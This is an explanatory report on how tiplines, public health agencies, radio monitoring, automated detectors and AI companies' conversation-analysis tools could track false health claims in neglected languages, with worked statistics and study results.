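People use tiplines for messages they find suspicious, so false messages should make up a larger share of tips than of messages in circulation. Suppose that 10,000 messages are circulating and 1% of them are false. Users send the tipline 10% of the false messages but only 1% of the others:

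- 100 false messages × 10% = 10 tips
- 9,900 other messages × 1% = 99 tips

The tipline receives 109 tips, of which about 9% are false, nine times the true share. More generally, if a fraction p of messages is false and users are r times as likely to forward a false one:

share of false tips = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Researchers know what share of tips are false, but usually not how much more likely users are to forward a false message to the tipline than any other message. If users were equally likely to forward any message, 9% of tips being false would mean that about 9% of messages were false. If they were 100 times as likely to forward false ones, the same share of false tips would mean that only about 0.1% of messages were false.

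The bias toward messages that people suspect also makes it hard to compare languages. If false messages were equally common in Hausa and English, but English speakers were quicker to suspect them, the English tipline would receive a higher proportion of false messages. Misinformation would then appear to be more common in English.

People are more likely to forward an AI-generated video of a doctor to a tipline if the doctor's lips move strangely, so the tipline would miss the convincing fakes. Tips are therefore better for discovering which claims are circulating than for estimating how common they are.

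### How claim matching works

The same rumour can reach a tipline hundreds of times in different words. Claim matching lets fact-checkers check it once and reuse the answer. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) includes two messages that a single fact-check could answer, both warning that barbers spread COVID-19. One says that a barber's napkin touches at least five noses, while the other says that a barber rubs four or five people's noses with a towel.

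The software first turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The software measures this with cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

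Kazemi and colleagues built a system for fact-checkers that automatically groups texts with a similarity score above 0.95. It suggests less similar pairs to a person, who accepts or rejects them. When a new message matches a claim that already has a fact-check, the tipline can reply immediately.

To make this work in Indian languages, the team started with a model that already produced good vectors for English, then trained a second model on pairs of translated sentences so that a Tamil sentence would get nearly the same vector as its English translation. The table shows how well the second model recognised matching claims, using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The cut-off is the similarity score that gave the best result in each language.

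| Language | Best F1 | Best cut-off | Matching pairs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.78 | About 60 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.87 | About 84 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.89 | About 42 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.96 | About 39 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.96 | About 33 |

The tests are small, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the cut-offs show why one setting does not suit every language. In English, most pairs scoring above 0.78 made the same claim. In Tamil, the model also gave high scores to many unrelated pairs, so it needed a much stricter cut-off and still performed poorly. A system tuned only on English would send Tamil speakers many irrelevant answers.

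A strict cut-off will miss some matches, leaving those users to wait for a person to check the claim. But a false match is more dangerous because it could give a patient an answer about the wrong medicine. It therefore makes sense to automate only the closest matches, even if this leaves more work for fact-checkers in languages that have few of them.

Newer models would probably improve on these 2021 results. In the Brazilian study, vectors from a recent Qwen model worked better for detecting vaccine misinformation than those from an older Portuguese model. But a language such as Hausa would still need its own test of claim matching and a collection of fact-checks to match against. Matching across languages could help with the shortage of fact-checks. A journalist reviewed 137 multilingual groups of tips and found that 132 of them each expressed a single claim. A fact-check in Hindi could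 therefore answer a question in Bengali, if somebody translates it well.

Shahi and Hale report that about 38% of tips were text, and the rest included images, audio and video. When a voice note is transcribed, an error in the name of a disease or drug could change the claim. Researchers often match images using a hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone crops or compresses the picture. A hash can find copies of one fake photograph of a doctor, but not a new picture that an image model has generated to illustrate the same claim. If a seller gives every version of a video a new presenter, software would have to compare the words or the meaning rather than the images.

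### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp tries to slow the spread of misinformation without reading messages by limiting forwarding. Users can forward a message to at most five groups at once. Once a message has been forwarded at least five times, they can forward it to only one group at a time.

Forwarding limits would work best if harmful messages depended on forwarding more than other messages do. Liu and colleagues studied this using their donated messages. They knew when a message appeared in each group but not where it had come from, so they used the timing to estimate its route. They then estimated how much of the route was missing from their sample. Harmful messages, which included hate speech and propaganda as well as misinformation, spread through longer chains and into more groups than other messages.

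This result supports limiting long chains, but it does not show how well the current limits work. Harmful messages spread further even with the limits in force, and might have spread further still without them. A proper test would compare similar messages with and without the limits, which only WhatsApp could easily arrange.

By contrast, the Brazilian vaccine study by Dos Santos and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between forwarding and misinformation. It covered one subject in public groups, so the two results do not contradict each other. But if accurate and false vaccine messages depend equally on forwarding, limiting it will slow a clinic's correction as much as the rumour it answers.

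### Whether tipline replies change beliefs

A tipline's reply goes to someone who was already suspicious enough to ask, so it can reduce belief in a rumour more widely only if that person passes it on. In the three-country donation study, group members challenged at most two of the 275 false messages. Garimella and colleagues found no fact-checks in the groups, even though fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of those messages.

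People may be more willing to share corrections from friends. Shahi and Hale cite research by Pasquetto and colleagues, who found that WhatsApp users often reshared corrections they had received from people close to them. However, users may share a correction without believing it. Kazemi and colleagues listed the impact of tipline replies as a question that still needed research.

Evidence from other settings may not apply. A researcher interviewed by CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre that studies India, cited a review which found that over 80% of misinformation studies took place in Western Europe or the United States. A useful trial would recruit people who had received the same health rumour, send a correction to a random half of them, and ask all of them weeks later what they believed. It should also record whether the correction arrived as text or as a voice note, since some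 recipients may be unable to read.

### Scanning messages on the phone

Software on a user's phone could check messages for known false claims before they are sent or after they arrive, without breaking end-to-end encryption. Kazemi and colleagues describe a proposal by Reis and colleagues to compare images on the phone with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that fact-checkers have debunked. They estimate that a system covering both images and text could identify up to 40% of shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers chose the right claims and worked quickly.

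One argument for detection is that corrections fail to reach private groups. More than a third of the false messages in the three-country study had already been fact-checked, and a warning on the phone could have delivered the fact-check to every recipient. False rumours can also do serious harm before anyone outside the group hears them. Liu and colleagues cite child-kidnapping rumours on WhatsApp that led to more than two dozen deaths in India.

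Defenders of privacy object that people use encrypted messaging because nobody else can inspect what they write. If software on the phone reports a match to a company or government, users lose that protection even though the encryption still works. The public also can't easily check a list of fingerprints, so a government could add political images to a list that began with false cures. People might also stop asking each other about HIV, abortion or mental illness. Garimella warns governments against weakening encryption in response to AI-generated content, having found so little of it in 2023. That argument would be weaker if such content became more common, though the objection to surveillance would still apply.

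Much of the disagreement depends on who controls the list and who learns about a match. Kazemi and colleagues compare their version to antivirus software, because users would choose a provider and decide what happens when it finds something. If only the user sees the warning, the privacy risk is much smaller, but a health agency learns nothing about which claims are spreading. The people most inclined to share rumours may also never install the software. A compulsory system that reported matches would give the agency more information, but it would involve the surveillance that opponents fear.

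Like Meta's labels on Facebook, scanning would depend on existing fact-checks, so it would be weakest in neglected languages. It would also be poor at detecting newly generated images in any language. Health advice can change, so fact-checkers would have to remove claims from the list when better evidence appeared.

*Synopsis* proposes looking for trends across many messages instead of checking each one against a list. The method represents messages as vectors and analyses them in encrypted form. In principle, a health agency could learn that messages about a vaccine had suddenly increased without learning who wrote them. The agency would still need people who speak the language to find out whether a false claim had caused the increase.

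## How public health agencies track false health claims, and how well it works

Social listening starts from people's questions, so a hotline worker may hear ten callers ask whether a vaccine causes infertility before anyone finds a post making the claim. The method also works in any language the staff speak. There is good evidence that it uncovers rumours, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people do.

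### The six steps

WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023) sets out the procedure for health workers who may have little money, time or technical help. Suppose a health department in northern Nigeria is about to offer the HPV vaccine and worries that the infertility rumour will return.

The department starts by choosing a narrow question, such as what concerns mothers of girls aged 9 to 14 have about the campaign. WHO and UNICEF advise against general searches on a disease, which take too long and produce little that a health programme can use. They also advise against counting false claims, because knowing the number does not help anyone decide what to do next.

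The second step is to choose sources. A report should draw on more than five that provide data regularly, including at least three about the group in question. The department could use hotline logs, notes from community meetings, local radio, search trends, messages that people forward to tiplines, and records of behaviour such as clinic visits. No single source has to represent the whole population, because the team looks for themes that recur in different kinds of source. For each one, the team notes the language, whom it leaves out and who will analyse it. In the two agencies' sample plan, native speakers analyse the content in their own language.

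In the third step, analysts go through each source and note people's questions and concerns, false claims, and narratives (the stories that connect pieces of information and give them meaning). They then combine the sources, decide whether each theme is emerging, persistent, re-emerging or declining, and give it a risk level. A first report cannot show trends because the team has nothing to compare it with. Most of this work is reading and discussion, with few statistics.

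The form that WHO and UNICEF provide for this step has no column for whether AI produced a claim. The department can answer a rumour without knowing its origin, but to find out whether AI-generated rumours were becoming more common, it would have to add the column and find a reliable way to fill it in.

The next step is to make recommendations, which need not involve communication. If mothers distrust the campaign because clinics turned their daughters away last time, more posters will not help, but a better vaccine supply might. The two agencies also advise health authorities against demanding that technology companies remove posts unless a government policy or mechanism supports it, because they expect unsupported demands to fail or invite misuse.

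The fifth step is a short report that names who should do what. In an emergency, its data should be no more than two weeks old, although getting approval to publish can take a long time. Finally, the department distributes the report and tracks whether anyone acted on it. This tracking may show that nurses received new training, but not whether more girls got the vaccine, so it doesn't replace an evaluation.

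### Topics and information voids

Analysts sort what they find using a taxonomy, a fixed scheme of topics and subtopics, so that they can compare one report with the next. WHO's taxonomies for outbreaks include topics such as community spread, hospitalisation and treatments. For vaccines, a team might use separate topics for practical obstacles, such as distance from a clinic, for what people think and feel about the vaccine, and for the influence of family and health workers.

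If a fixed classification scheme has no topic for a new rumour, an analyst may put it under the wrong one or leave it out. WHO and UNICEF therefore advise teams to start from what people are saying and adjust the scheme to fit. This seems especially important when a team uses an English scheme for another language, since people may describe an illness in terms that the scheme does not contain.

The taxonomy also helps analysts spot information voids, which are common questions that people cannot find good answers to. The two agencies give an example from an online forum where LGBTQ+ people discussed mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. Members wanted to know what counted as close contact and whom to ask about vaccination. In the same discussions, people claimed that chamomile tea bags could cure the rash.

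An information void is harder to detect than a false claim because there may be no false post to find, only a question that people keep asking. The agencies' sample plan for a health hotline therefore includes recording topics for which operators have no prepared answer. If the Nigerian department found that callers kept asking how the vaccine affects periods, it could write an answer before a rumour spread. An English page would not fill the void for mothers who read only Hausa, or who do not read.

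### How agencies rank claims

No department can answer every rumour. WHO and UNICEF suggest four levels, which each agency should adapt to its own country and question.

| Level | Circulation | Effect on health behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Limited, with little local relevance | No evidence of harm | People discuss another country's advice on a virus that does not exist in theirs |
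| Moderate risk | Some, with some local versions | Anecdotal evidence of harm | An election candidate claims that masks in schools lowered test scores |
| High risk | Wide, in several communities | Systematic evidence of harm | Fears about a flu vaccine and fertility fill the press, and very few pregnant women get vaccinated |
| Positive | Varies | Encourages healthy behaviour | A film about a mental health scheme inspires other towns to copy it |

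The number of posts is a poor guide to risk. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, people in Europe and North America discussed the disease heavily on social media, although their risk was extremely low. The affected countries had fewer internet users and fewer posts. A rumour in one small group can also do great harm. If refugees hear that they are not eligible for a vaccine, they may stay away, even if nobody outside their community repeats the claim.

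This is good advice for neglected languages, where a dangerous rumour may produce few public posts. But the risk levels can lead to claims in those languages being rated too low. A claim rated high risk should have wide circulation and systematic evidence of harm, and monitors are unlikely to find either in a language with one source and no surveys. The department might rate a Hausa rumour as moderate only because nobody has measured its effects. It could avoid this by scoring possible harm separately from the strength of the evidence, so that a lack of data leads to more research instead of a lower rank.

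Experience with earlier false claims can also fill some of the gap. According to WHO and UNICEF, the claim that vaccines cause infertility has appeared with vaccines against polio, Ebola, COVID-19, measles, HPV and influenza. The department can therefore record an answer in Hausa before this year's version appears.

### The main systems and whether they still run

Several systems collect material for this kind of analysis, but they differ in purpose and some may no longer be active.

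| System | What it follows | Languages | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's EARS | Online discussion of COVID-19 | Several, with more added over time | The pandemic; current status unclear |
| WHO's EIOS | Public reports of possible health threats | Multilingual interface | New version in October 2025 |
| Africa Infodemic Response Alliance | Health rumours and concerns in Africa | English keywords in one 2025 search | A trends report in 2025 |
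| South African working group | Social media, news, WhatsApp, call centres and community feedback | Responses in all 12 official languages | Reports from 2021 to 2023 |
| Rumour tracking by aid organisations | What people tell staff and volunteers | Depends on the staff | Varies by emergency |

EARS stands for Early AI-Supported Response with Social Listening. *An Adaptive Digital Intelligence System to Support Infodemic Management*, by White, Cabalero and colleagues, describes how WHO added languages, countries and more detailed analysis to EARS as users asked for them. The account is not independent, because White and colleagues work for WHO and the company Citibeats. A 2025 review by Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation*, reports that EARS was better than traditional keyword filters at finding relevant material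 and leaving out the rest.

Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), by contrast, searches public information for early signs of outbreaks and other threats. Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025) reports that more than 110 countries use it. In October 2025, the EIOS newsletter announced a version with AI and a multilingual interface. The interface helps staff use the system, but the software may not be able to interpret rumours in every language the interface supports.

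The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a network backed by WHO, supports national teams and publishes its own reports. *Managing an infodemic in the global south* (Combrink, Mkungeka and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Africa's working group followed the alliance's guidelines. The group brought together the health department, universities and other partners, and had its advice translated into every official language. It is therefore a better model for a multilingual country than a search with English keywords, although translating the advice does not ensure that the monitoring covered every language equally well.

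Rumour tracking depends less on software than other tracking methods do. Organisations such as UNICEF and Internews, a non-profit that supports local media, have used it to log what people hear and repeat in their communities. They can do this in any language their staff share with the people they meet. WHO and UNICEF list rumour tracking among the sources that responders set up for a particular emergency. A log may therefore stop when the emergency ends and be unavailable for the next routine vaccination campaign.

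Funding has become less secure since January 2025, when the United States announced its withdrawal from WHO. It also dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, that year. It is unclear how much of the lost money had paid for infodemic monitoring. Funding was already a concern in 2024, when 103 epidemiologists and virologists named misinformation, distrust of health officials and a lack of funding as the main barriers to preparing for pandemics, in a survey cited in *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* (Abdi and Issack, 2026).

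The new version of EIOS shows that WHO kept investing in software after the cuts began, but monitoring also requires staff. An agency can keep a dashboard running after losing the Hausa speakers who could explain what it shows. Counts of trained staff by language, before and after 2025, would measure the damage better than a list of systems still online.

### Listening to the radio in Uganda

Agencies can use radio to hear people who do not use social media. *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions* (Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues) cites figures showing that over 55% of Ugandans get information from the radio and 7.3% from the internet. Many stations run phone-in programmes, where listeners discuss their worries in local languages. These broadcasts are public, so recording them raises fewer privacy problems than collecting WhatsApp messages.

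The team studied an Ebola outbreak that Uganda declared in September 2022. For three months, it recorded six stations in the affected areas from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. Speech recognition software turned the broadcasts into text, and a second program searched the text for words connected with Ebola. Analysts then listened to hundreds of the selected clips, noted who was speaking and wrote down in English what they said.

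The software made far more mistakes in Luganda, a major Ugandan language, than in English. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| English radio | 4.2% |
| Luganda, public speech collection | 30% |
| Luganda radio | 47% |

The English test used only 20 minutes of audio, so its figure is uncertain, but the gap is very large. The English software also needed much less training. The team started with OpenAI's Whisper, a model that already recognised English well, and added 1.8 hours of English radio. The Luganda software was trained on about 245 hours of recordings and still got nearly half the words wrong in broadcasts, where music, background noise and people talking over each other make recognition harder.

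A transcript with that many errors could easily reverse the meaning of a health claim. The method still worked because the software only had to find clips for people to listen to and judge. In 7.5 hours of Luganda radio, 11 keywords occurred a total of 89 times, and the software correctly found at least 84 of those occurrences. Splitting the work this way suits a neglected language because software can be useful for searching long before it is good enough to judge what someone means.

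The team and health experts could not predict which words people would use, so they kept revising the keyword list as they listened. During COVID-19, for instance, "president" and "curfew" often signalled a conversation about health. They would have missed any rumour that used none of the words on the list.

The clips also contained relatively little public opinion. Only 80 came from listeners who phoned in, while 255 were government adverts, 188 came from journalists and presenters, and another 188 came from officials. About three quarters of the community speakers were men, perhaps because fewer women in rural areas own phones. Only women mentioned domestic violence, and they spoke more than men about food shortages. A health ministry that only counted the most common topics could have missed both concerns.

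Some callers objected to testing Ebola vaccines on Ugandans, and one said the people behind the trials should start with their own bodies. This remark expressed distrust and was not exactly a false claim. The worry had some basis, because Uganda had no licensed vaccine at the time and officials were considering unlicensed ones. A detector of false posts might have missed the remark, but the ministry learned from it what it would have to explain.

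Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues published their analysis in 2024, long after the outbreak, so it shows what radio monitoring can find but not whether it helped at the time. An earlier project by UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation programme, did supply results to Uganda's health ministry during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation*, the programme credits the project with improving public trust in the response, but that is its own assessment.

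The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak in May 2026, after the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks. According to AP's *As Ebola spreads in Congo, a radio station tries to stop health* (2026), many people dismissed the outbreak as a "Western conspiracy", and a community station in Bunia began broadcasting daily updates. Farm Radio International's *Radio helps listeners distinguish Ebola from COVID-19 in Uganda* (2026) describes a producer in eastern Uganda whose programmes give official advice in local languages and let listeners ask questions. Such programmes could collect rumours as well as answer them if somebody kept a record of the calls.

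WHO has considered doing this on a larger scale. Slides by Morgan (2025) show local FM broadcasts passing through speech recognition and a social listening platform into EIOS. It is unclear whether this system is in routine use, or how accurate it is in languages such as Luganda.

### Automated detection in neglected languages

Social media has more posts than analysts can read. A detector, which labels each post as probably true or probably false, could help them choose which posts to read. The broadest recent test of detectors covers general news, and a much smaller one covers health.

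The larger test, *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026), uses over 201,000 items in 78 languages. Some are claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, and others are true and false news items that language models wrote or edited. The team trained ten detectors on English alone, then again on all the languages together. The table reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false items, where 100 is perfect. The last two rows show how detectors trained on this dataset performed on 28 outside collections.

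| Test | 20 high-resource languages | 58 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten detectors, trained on English | 81.9 | 72.0 |
| Average of ten detectors, trained on all languages | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| Best detector (LaBSE), trained on all languages | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| LaBSE, on outside collections | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Best detector on outside collections (mDeBERTa) | 65.1 | 59.5 |

Training on all the languages cut the average gap from 9.9 points to 3.7, which suggests that much of the problem is a shortage of examples, and money could fix that. The last two rows show that LaBSE was almost perfect on items from the dataset it was trained on, but its score fell by about half on outside material. It had probably learned features of that dataset, such as the style of its AI-written articles, more than any general way to recognise a falsehood.

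An agency should therefore distrust a high score from a test that resembles the training data. The outside collections covered 53 languages, so they do not show how the detectors would perform in all 78. The fact-checked items also came mainly from Europe and South Asia, so there was less human-written material in African and Indigenous languages. The general-purpose language models in the study did much worse than the better trained detectors, but they were small, so their results are weak evidence of how the leading commercial models of 2026 would perform.

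*Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers Bangla, also called Bengali. The researchers used software to translate the transcripts of 286 English videos, mostly about mental health, into Bangla. Two native speakers, one of them a health expert, corrected the translations. The researchers then asked small models that can run offline to find health claims and identify the false ones.

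In the table, recall is the share of relevant items that a model found, and precision is the share of its findings that were correct.

| Model | F1, English | F1, Bangla | Recall, Bangla | Precision, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42% | 64% | 53% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 56% | 41% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 23% | 15% | 50% |
| Ministral 8B | 20% | 17% | 11% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19% | 15% | 9% | 41% |

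Three of the five models did worse in Bangla, one did equally well and one did much better. The choice of model mattered more than the language, and even the best model missed nearly half the items. Farid and colleagues sometimes describe the scores as measuring how well a model finds claims and sometimes how well it detects false ones. A missed item could therefore be a health claim that the model did not find or a false claim that it did not identify as false.

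Performance also varied greatly between videos. When the team scored each video separately and averaged the scores, Phi-4's F1 in Bangla dropped from 64% to about 15%. The model evidently did well on some videos and failed almost completely on others. This is worse for monitoring than the same number of misses spread evenly, because an agency could miss every mention of a particular claim. Translated transcripts also lack Bangla speakers' own slang and references to local remedies, so real posts may be harder for the model.

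### The cost of false alarms

False posts are usually a small minority, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. In an invented example, an agency collects 10,000 posts, 100 of which contain a false health claim. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of false posts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other posts that it does not flag.

| | Stronger detector | Weaker detector |
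|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| False posts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Other posts flagged by mistake | 495 | 1,485 |
| Total for staff to check | 585 | 1,545 |
| Share of flagged posts that are false | 15% | 4% |

The stronger detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 posts that contain no false claim, and the weaker one flags 15%. If each check takes two minutes, staff would need about 20 hours to check the stronger detector's list and 52 hours to check the weaker one's, which would be longer but contain fewer false posts. An agency with a strong detector in English and a weak one in Hausa would therefore need more staff for Hausa and would still find fewer false posts in that language.

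In general, if p is the share of posts that are false:

share of flagged posts that are false = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, so agencies can easily improve it without changing the detector, by selecting posts about vaccines before looking for false ones. In the Brazilian WhatsApp study, medical reviewers classed about 30% of vaccine messages as misinformation. If 3,000 of the 10,000 posts were false, the weaker detector would find 1,800 of them and raise 1,050 false alarms, so 63% of its flags would be correct. Because of this dependence on p, a score from a test set that is half true and half false can make a detector look far more useful than it would be in practice.

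Missed posts are harder to notice than false alarms. In the first example, the weaker detector misses 40 false posts among the 8,455 it does not flag, or about one in 211. Staff who checked 200 unflagged posts at random might find one or none, and wrongly conclude that the detector was missing very little.

An agency can tolerate some misses because it needs to identify the claims being spread, not find every post. If 100 false posts repeat five rumours, finding 60 of the posts may be enough to discover all five. It will not be enough if one rumour relies on a slang term that the detector does not recognise. Hotline logs and community meetings can reveal such a rumour, so they are worth keeping even after the agency buys better software.

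### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

Health agencies run these systems to help people make better decisions, but most research has not examined whether the systems achieve this. Combrink and colleagues give the most detailed account of a national system. They analysed 91 South African reports from 2021 to 2023 and extracted 964 instances of misinformation and 573 recommended actions. More than half the instances fell under a broad COVID-19 heading, and 249 of those concerned side effects.

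These numbers show that the system was active and regularly linked rumours to proposed responses. They do not measure how common the rumours were, since a claim that reached millions could count the same as one that reached a few hundred. Some entries were not false claims. The 62 under COVID-19 vaccination included 17 on access to vaccines and 21 on hesitancy. Combrink and colleagues used only the sections on misinformation and proposed actions, so their data cannot show whether anyone carried the actions out. They also state that they did not evaluate whether the responses worked.

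Reviews of the wider research have the same gap. Cianciulli and colleagues examined 63 studies of digital tools against health misinformation, of which 34 dealt with monitoring. Only one of the 63 came from WHO's African region, although another 14 covered several countries or the whole world. The studies relied heavily on indirect measures, such as how accurately a model classifies posts. One study from Taiwan came closer to measuring behaviour, finding that weekly vaccination rates were lower when fake news was more common. This correlation does not show whether tracking misinformation has any effect.

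Abdulrauf, Lawal and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies on Africa that met their criteria for *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Social Media Analysis of Vaccine Hesitancy, Confidence, and Trust*. Most of the studies analyzed posts from X, which few people use in many African countries. Researchers usually tested their models only on data from the same source, and few connected their findings to vaccination records or evaluated any outcome.

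Several of the 13 studies used software to score posts as positive, neutral or negative, including one of 21,084 South African tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. WHO and UNICEF warn against relying on these scores because the software misreads sarcasm, humour and emojis, and one platform's users do not represent the whole population. A country's score could improve even if parents who never use X were still just as worried.

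Liu and Yue (2026), in *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, reviewed 100 studies published between February 2020 and October 2022. They found a similar emphasis, with much more work on detecting and describing misinformation than on whether responses to it worked.

This evidence does not show whether surveillance changed what people did. The reviews covered research in a few databases, mostly in English, and health departments may evaluate their own work without publishing the results. Some benefits also do not depend on changing anyone's mind. If social listening reveals that a community cannot get rapid tests, the health service can send more, which would be worthwhile even if the rumours about the tests continued.

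The case for spending more on surveillance is weaker when the same money could pay for vaccinators or longer clinic hours. Comparing rumours before and after a report would not settle whether the extra spending is justified because, as in the study of AFP's fact-checks, some of the rumours might have faded anyway.

A better test would randomly assign districts to three groups during a vaccination campaign. The first group would receive regular reports on local rumours and money to act on them, the second would receive the same money without the reports, and the third would run the campaign as usual. Researchers could then compare the share of eligible girls vaccinated in each group. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the surveillance.

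## Whether AI companies and platforms could adopt these public health methods

A mother in Kano who is too embarrassed to ask a nurse whether the HPV vaccine causes infertility may ask a chatbot instead. AI companies receive such questions in every language their users write, but health agencies cannot see them. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare and that over 40 million people ask it healthcare questions every day.

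Health agencies also sort the questions they collect, rank them by risk, have native speakers interpret them, respond, and check what happened next. AI companies and social media platforms already do parts of this work, mostly for other purposes.

### The questions companies can see

People who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI can also break down health questions by location. In the United States, it counted about 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital, and ranked the states by these messages.

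OpenAI should be able to count vaccine questions by language, because it already classifies both users' languages and the subjects of their messages. It has not published such a count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) offers regularly updated figures by topic, country and age, but none of its charts covers language.

Microsoft has published more about health. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed over 500,000 conversations with the company's chatbot from January 2026, about 45% of them in English. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Such questions became more common in the evening and at night, when clinics and many hotlines are closed. Microsoft compared conversations by device and time of day, but not by language.

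Chat records may also include people health campaigns particularly need to hear from. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, such as a child, compared with 1% of men's.

But chat records are only one source, and WHO and UNICEF recommend using more than five. Chat records leave out people who don't use chatbots, people who run a downloaded model and people who use a service that keeps no readable record, such as Meta's Incognito Chat. Social media platforms have public posts, searches and user complaints, but these are also incomplete. To find out whether a rumour in its records is also spreading offline, a company would need hotline logs or notes from community meetings, which health agencies hold.

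### How companies analyse private conversations

Anthropic's system for studying conversations is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
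4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes any description that contains private information.

Analysts then see the groups but not the conversations. At 2024 prices, Anthropic estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

To test Clio, Anthropic had a model write about 19,500 conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, and at least 92% in every language. The languages included Hindi, Arabic and Afrikaans, but not Hausa, Igbo or Swahili. Conversations written by a model probably also contain less slang than real ones, so the test is weak evidence of how well Clio would handle a vaccine rumour in Sheng.

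Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems it had not predicted. Before the 2024 US elections, it selected conversations about American politics, grouped them, and searched the groups for misuse. It could do the same for vaccine conversations during an immunisation campaign. Clio also revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Someone who used many accounts to write false health articles might leave a similar pattern.

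Anthropic switches off the minimum group size for these safety searches and lets a few authorised employees trace results to accounts, so that it can find people who are abusing the service. OpenAI has likewise published reports on influence operations that used its models. A team that looks for misuse has no reason to notice when a patient gets a wrong answer about malaria, because the patient has not abused the service.

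### Sorting questions by claim

Companies usually classify conversations by what the user wants. Microsoft's scheme has 12 categories, including symptom questions, insurance and medical paperwork. The largest, general health information, accounts for over 40% of conversations. It would include both "Does this vaccine cause infertility?" and "Which foods contain iron?"

A health agency needs a second level of topics that separates vaccine safety from nutrition, and a third that separates fears about fertility from fears about fever. Microsoft's method could probably produce these levels, since Costa-Gomes and colleagues already used a model to group the conversations within each category by theme. Companies could also reuse existing topics. Abdulrauf and colleagues describe a project in 21 African countries that sorted over 300,000 posts and articles about vaccines into nine subtopics, which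 local communication teams helped to refine.

Microsoft's system converts every conversation into a short English summary before sorting it, so an Igbo question and a Hausa question about the same rumour can end up in the same group. But the summary discards the words people used, including local names for diseases and slang for vaccines. Monitors need those words to search for the rumour elsewhere and to write a reply that people will understand. A company could keep a list of terms in the original language and include only those that many users had written.

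### Why small languages need their own samples

A random sample of all conversations will contain very few in a small language. In an invented example, 0.02% of a company's chats are in Igbo, and 1% of the Igbo chats contain a false health claim. A random sample of 100,000 chats would include about 20 in Igbo. If q is the share of Igbo chats with a false claim and n is the number of Igbo chats in the sample:

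chance of seeing at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.01 and n at 20, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The company would probably find none and might conclude that Igbo had no problem. With a separate sample of 500 Igbo chats, the chance rises to over 99%.

Recognising a rumour takes more than seeing one false claim, however. Suppose one rumour accounts for a fifth of the false claims, and an analyst would notice it after seeing it three times. The table shows how many Igbo chats the company would need to notice it.

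| Igbo chats in the sample | Chats of all languages needed to find them | Chance of seeing any false claim | Chance of seeing the rumour three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100,000 | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 500 | 2.5 million | Over 99% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 25 million | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The company can find more false health claims in a small sample by choosing only chats about health. If one Igbo chat in ten was about health and all the false health claims were in those chats, a sample of 500 health chats would contain about 50 false claims, instead of the five in a sample of 500 drawn from all Igbo chats.

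The 1% in the example is invented, but it may be roughly right. In the donated ChatGPT histories, 7.7% of conversations concerned health, and a model rated about 22% of those as high-risk. Of the high-risk conversations a researcher examined, 48% contained incorrect or harmful advice. Multiplying these three percentages gives a very rough estimate of 0.8% of all conversations, which is not specific to Igbo.

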